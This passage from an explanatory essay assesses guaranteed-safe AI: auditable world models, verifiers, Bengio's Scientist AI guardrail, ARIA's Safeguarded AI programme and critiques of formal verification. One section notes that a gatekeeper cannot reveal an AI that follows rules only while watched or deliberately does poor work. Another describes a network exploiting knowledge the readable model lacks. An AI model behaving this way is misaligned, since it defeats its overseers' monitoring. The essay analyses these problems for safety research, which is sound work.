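| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

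LeWorldModel would be at level 1. A learned Blocksworld model that a person has checked line by line comes close to level 3, although its schemas do not allow for chance. It falls short of level 4 because nobody has proved that the schemas follow from the physics of blocks and grippers.

The verifier is rated on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The proof about K would be at level 10, which is for proofs short enough for people to read and check. But the proof's specification is only at level 4 of 7 when a neural network decides from an image whether the arm is holding a block, so even a perfect proof can depend on a much weaker link to the world.

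### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, leads a related project. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system could, for example, serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

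The system would keep many theories and interpretations, weighted by how plausible they are. Suppose a robot must not "endanger" anyone, and three readings of that word have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An action has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the rule under each of the two likelier readings and a 50 per cent chance under the other. The overall risk is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

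With a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the action, even though a system that used only the most likely reading would allow it.

The theories in this design would be readable causal explanations in words or mathematics, but the inference machine would be a neural network. Bengio and colleagues expect that its answers will often be impossible to interpret fully. Writing down that rain makes grass wet is easy, but working out from wet grass whether it has rained means weighing every other possible cause. Realistic questions involve too many combinations to add up exactly, so the network would estimate the answer.

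The latest version relies even less on readability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their argument on how the predictor learns. The training data distinguish facts from claims that somebody made, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under stated assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous with its guardrail in place. Serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, which nothing in the training favours. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

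### What has been built

Scientist AI is still at an early stage. The 2026 paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims, but no algorithm for doing it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, says the team has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026). Funding is now less of an obstacle because Canada and Germany will provide up to $300 million, as Fortin reports in *ALL IN 2026* (2026).

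Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the other large effort. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

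In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of that plan that would have trained specialized AI systems to use its tools. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills soon anyway. It moved the £18 million for that work to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check formal models. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proofs for real software and hardware.

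ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes. Existing projects of this kind will continue to their planned end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and to politics, not to a failed attempt at world modelling, so they are not evidence that the approach can't work. But they leave the hardest part of the approach largely untested. Neither LawZero nor ARIA has reported an AI agent safeguarded by a complete world model, specification and verifier.

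### Is the world too complicated?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

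Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also considers such modelling far beyond current science.

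A reader replied to Dickson that some of the proposals are much narrower. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require a simulated body. The reader is right about that example, but the machine might still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Dickson's objection applies in full to a more ambitious example from the same paper, in which the world model relates molecular structures to disease.

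Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step, a plan of n steps that passes the check will meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of completing every step without an error is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A 99 per cent chance over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

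The limit on errors also has to hold in the situations the AI chooses, which may not resemble the test data. Bengio and colleagues warn that a search for the best plan can find "false treasures", which exist only in the model. A model that is accurate on average can therefore be wrong about the plans that look best.

For people and other things that are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against all of them. If a person beside the Blocksworld table may move any uncovered block that isn't in the arm, the proof that the arm never holds two blocks still works, because none of these moves changes what the arm is holding. But although the model is still readable, no plan can now guarantee that A ends up on B, since the person may take it off again.

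Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This shows at most that an accurate model is possible. The model might exist only inside the AI's own network, where the overseers can't read it.

### Who checks the specification?

A proof that a system follows a rule is only as useful as the rule itself. "The arm never holds two blocks" is easy to state precisely, but "never give harmful advice" is hard, because harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure of harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once an AI searches for plans that satisfy it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

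Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety requires people to define what they want from an AI. Regulators and other outsiders can at least challenge a written specification. AI systems could also propose specifications or find cases where two versions conflict.

Ammann accepts that, as AI produces more of the proofs, people still have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the ARIA programme therefore develops ways for people to inspect these, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. Faster proofs make this human work more important because they don't correct a badly chosen rule.

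Dickson raises a related problem with physical machines. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesizer is correct, the buyer has to know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or secret back door. With a chatbot on someone else's server, the user can't inspect the system at all. Tamper-evident hardware, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, might help, but inspectors would still have to trust or examine it.

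### The AI's reasons and hidden knowledge

A world model predicts what an action will do, but not which action an AI will choose or why. The gatekeeper design doesn't need that information because it checks every output, whatever the reason for it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. Similarly, it may be easier to build a readable model of a domain than to make a capable AI readable.

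Reading the AI itself is possible in very small cases. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method turned a network trained to add numbers into Python code. The team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

However, a gatekeeper blocks only what the specification forbids. It can't reveal that an AI follows the rules only while being watched or is deliberately doing poor work. To detect either, overseers still need to study the AI's behaviour or internal activity.

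An AI's neural network may also have learned things that the readable model leaves out. For example, it may have learned that a certain push makes a tower fall towards a person, while the readable model has no facts about falling towers or people. The verifier would approve the push, because nothing in the readable model connects it with harm. This could happen even if the AI intends no harm and is only trying to clear the table quickly.

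Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where it can't be exact. They also suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong and handing control to a simpler backup system if they appear. A backup is needed because some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, can't just switch off. These measures reduce the risk, but a monitor can detect only what its sensors and model represent.

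In a stricter design, an ordinary planner chooses the actions using only the readable model, so no hidden knowledge affects the choice. This is how pix2pred and SkillWrapper control robots. But such a robot can't use an opportunity its model doesn't describe, and a neural network may still produce the movements that carry out each action.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly with simpler prediction tasks in mind. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton warned against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good reason. He also noted that simple models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks, which can make the simple models hard to understand too. Latplan has the same problem because its simple rules are written in terms of unnamed bits whose meaning is obscure.

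Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), calling the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for well-structured data with meaningful features. In one example, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US courts.

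Later measurements support Rudin for data of that kind. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. The columns of such tables already have meanings, whereas a system working from camera images must first turn pixels into facts such as on(A, B). The methods that do this well are neural. The evidence therefore favours readable rules built on top of neural perception, but has little bearing on making perception itself readable.

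In small robot tests, pix2pred planned better than a vision-language model working alone, which supports the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues go further and claim that Scientist AI could match or exceed the predictive power of a single large network. They offer arguments for this but no measurements, and acknowledge that systems that must learn their world model have generally been less successful so far. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a readable model of human behaviour, which is especially complex, may have to be less accurate.

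### A large difference in scale

Researchers have tested the image-based symbolic learners only on puzzles, toy planning domains and small robot tasks with a few objects. Neural world models learn from far more varied data. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through in real time and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. No symbolic learner described so far comes close to this range. However, V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3 are both black-box simulators, which puts them at level 1 on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use.

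### World models written as programs

A language model can also write a world model as an ordinary computer program. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested this in 2024 and thought such a model could reach level 2 or 3, possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expected predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty.

Results from games are encouraging. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave a language model the rules of a game in words, along with records of play. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next state and detect the end of the game. A standard search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. The method was tested on ten games, four of them newly invented, and in nine it did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves itself. Newer language models may narrow that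 gap by playing better, but they may also write better programs.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models less tidy worlds by combining many small programs, each predicting one regularity. It learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a small amount of gameplay.

Programs can describe speeds, counts and chance events, which are awkward or impossible to describe in plain STRIPS. This makes programs a more plausible way to model complicated domains, but also harder to check. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a forbidden state, so a builder has to restrict the language or settle for a limited search. A program thousands of lines long may also be too long to read in practice. The first of these systems received rules and game records as text and the second received lists of objects, so neither had to learn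 its facts from raw images.

### Where the case is strongest now

The argument works best for a robot with a fixed set of skills, a known list of objects and an enclosed workspace, such as an arm that sorts parts in a cage. Its model can be small enough for a person to audit, the planner can use that model to choose every action, and the arm can usually stop safely when a reading looks wrong. The important rules can also depend on facts that simple sensors measure directly, such as whether the gripper is holding something or the cage door is open.

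Software is another strong case, because a program is already written in symbols and its rules don't have to be learned from images. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams, including on a crewed helicopter. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs, but not hardware faults.

Safety is much harder to prove for a household robot. Dalrymple and colleagues give it the specification that no harm should come to people, and proving that would require a model of the home and everyone in it. A builder could prove something narrower, such as that the robot never carries a hot pan while a sensor detects a child in the kitchen. The argument is weakest for a general AI whose main output is text, because the effects of an answer depend on what its readers believe and do next.
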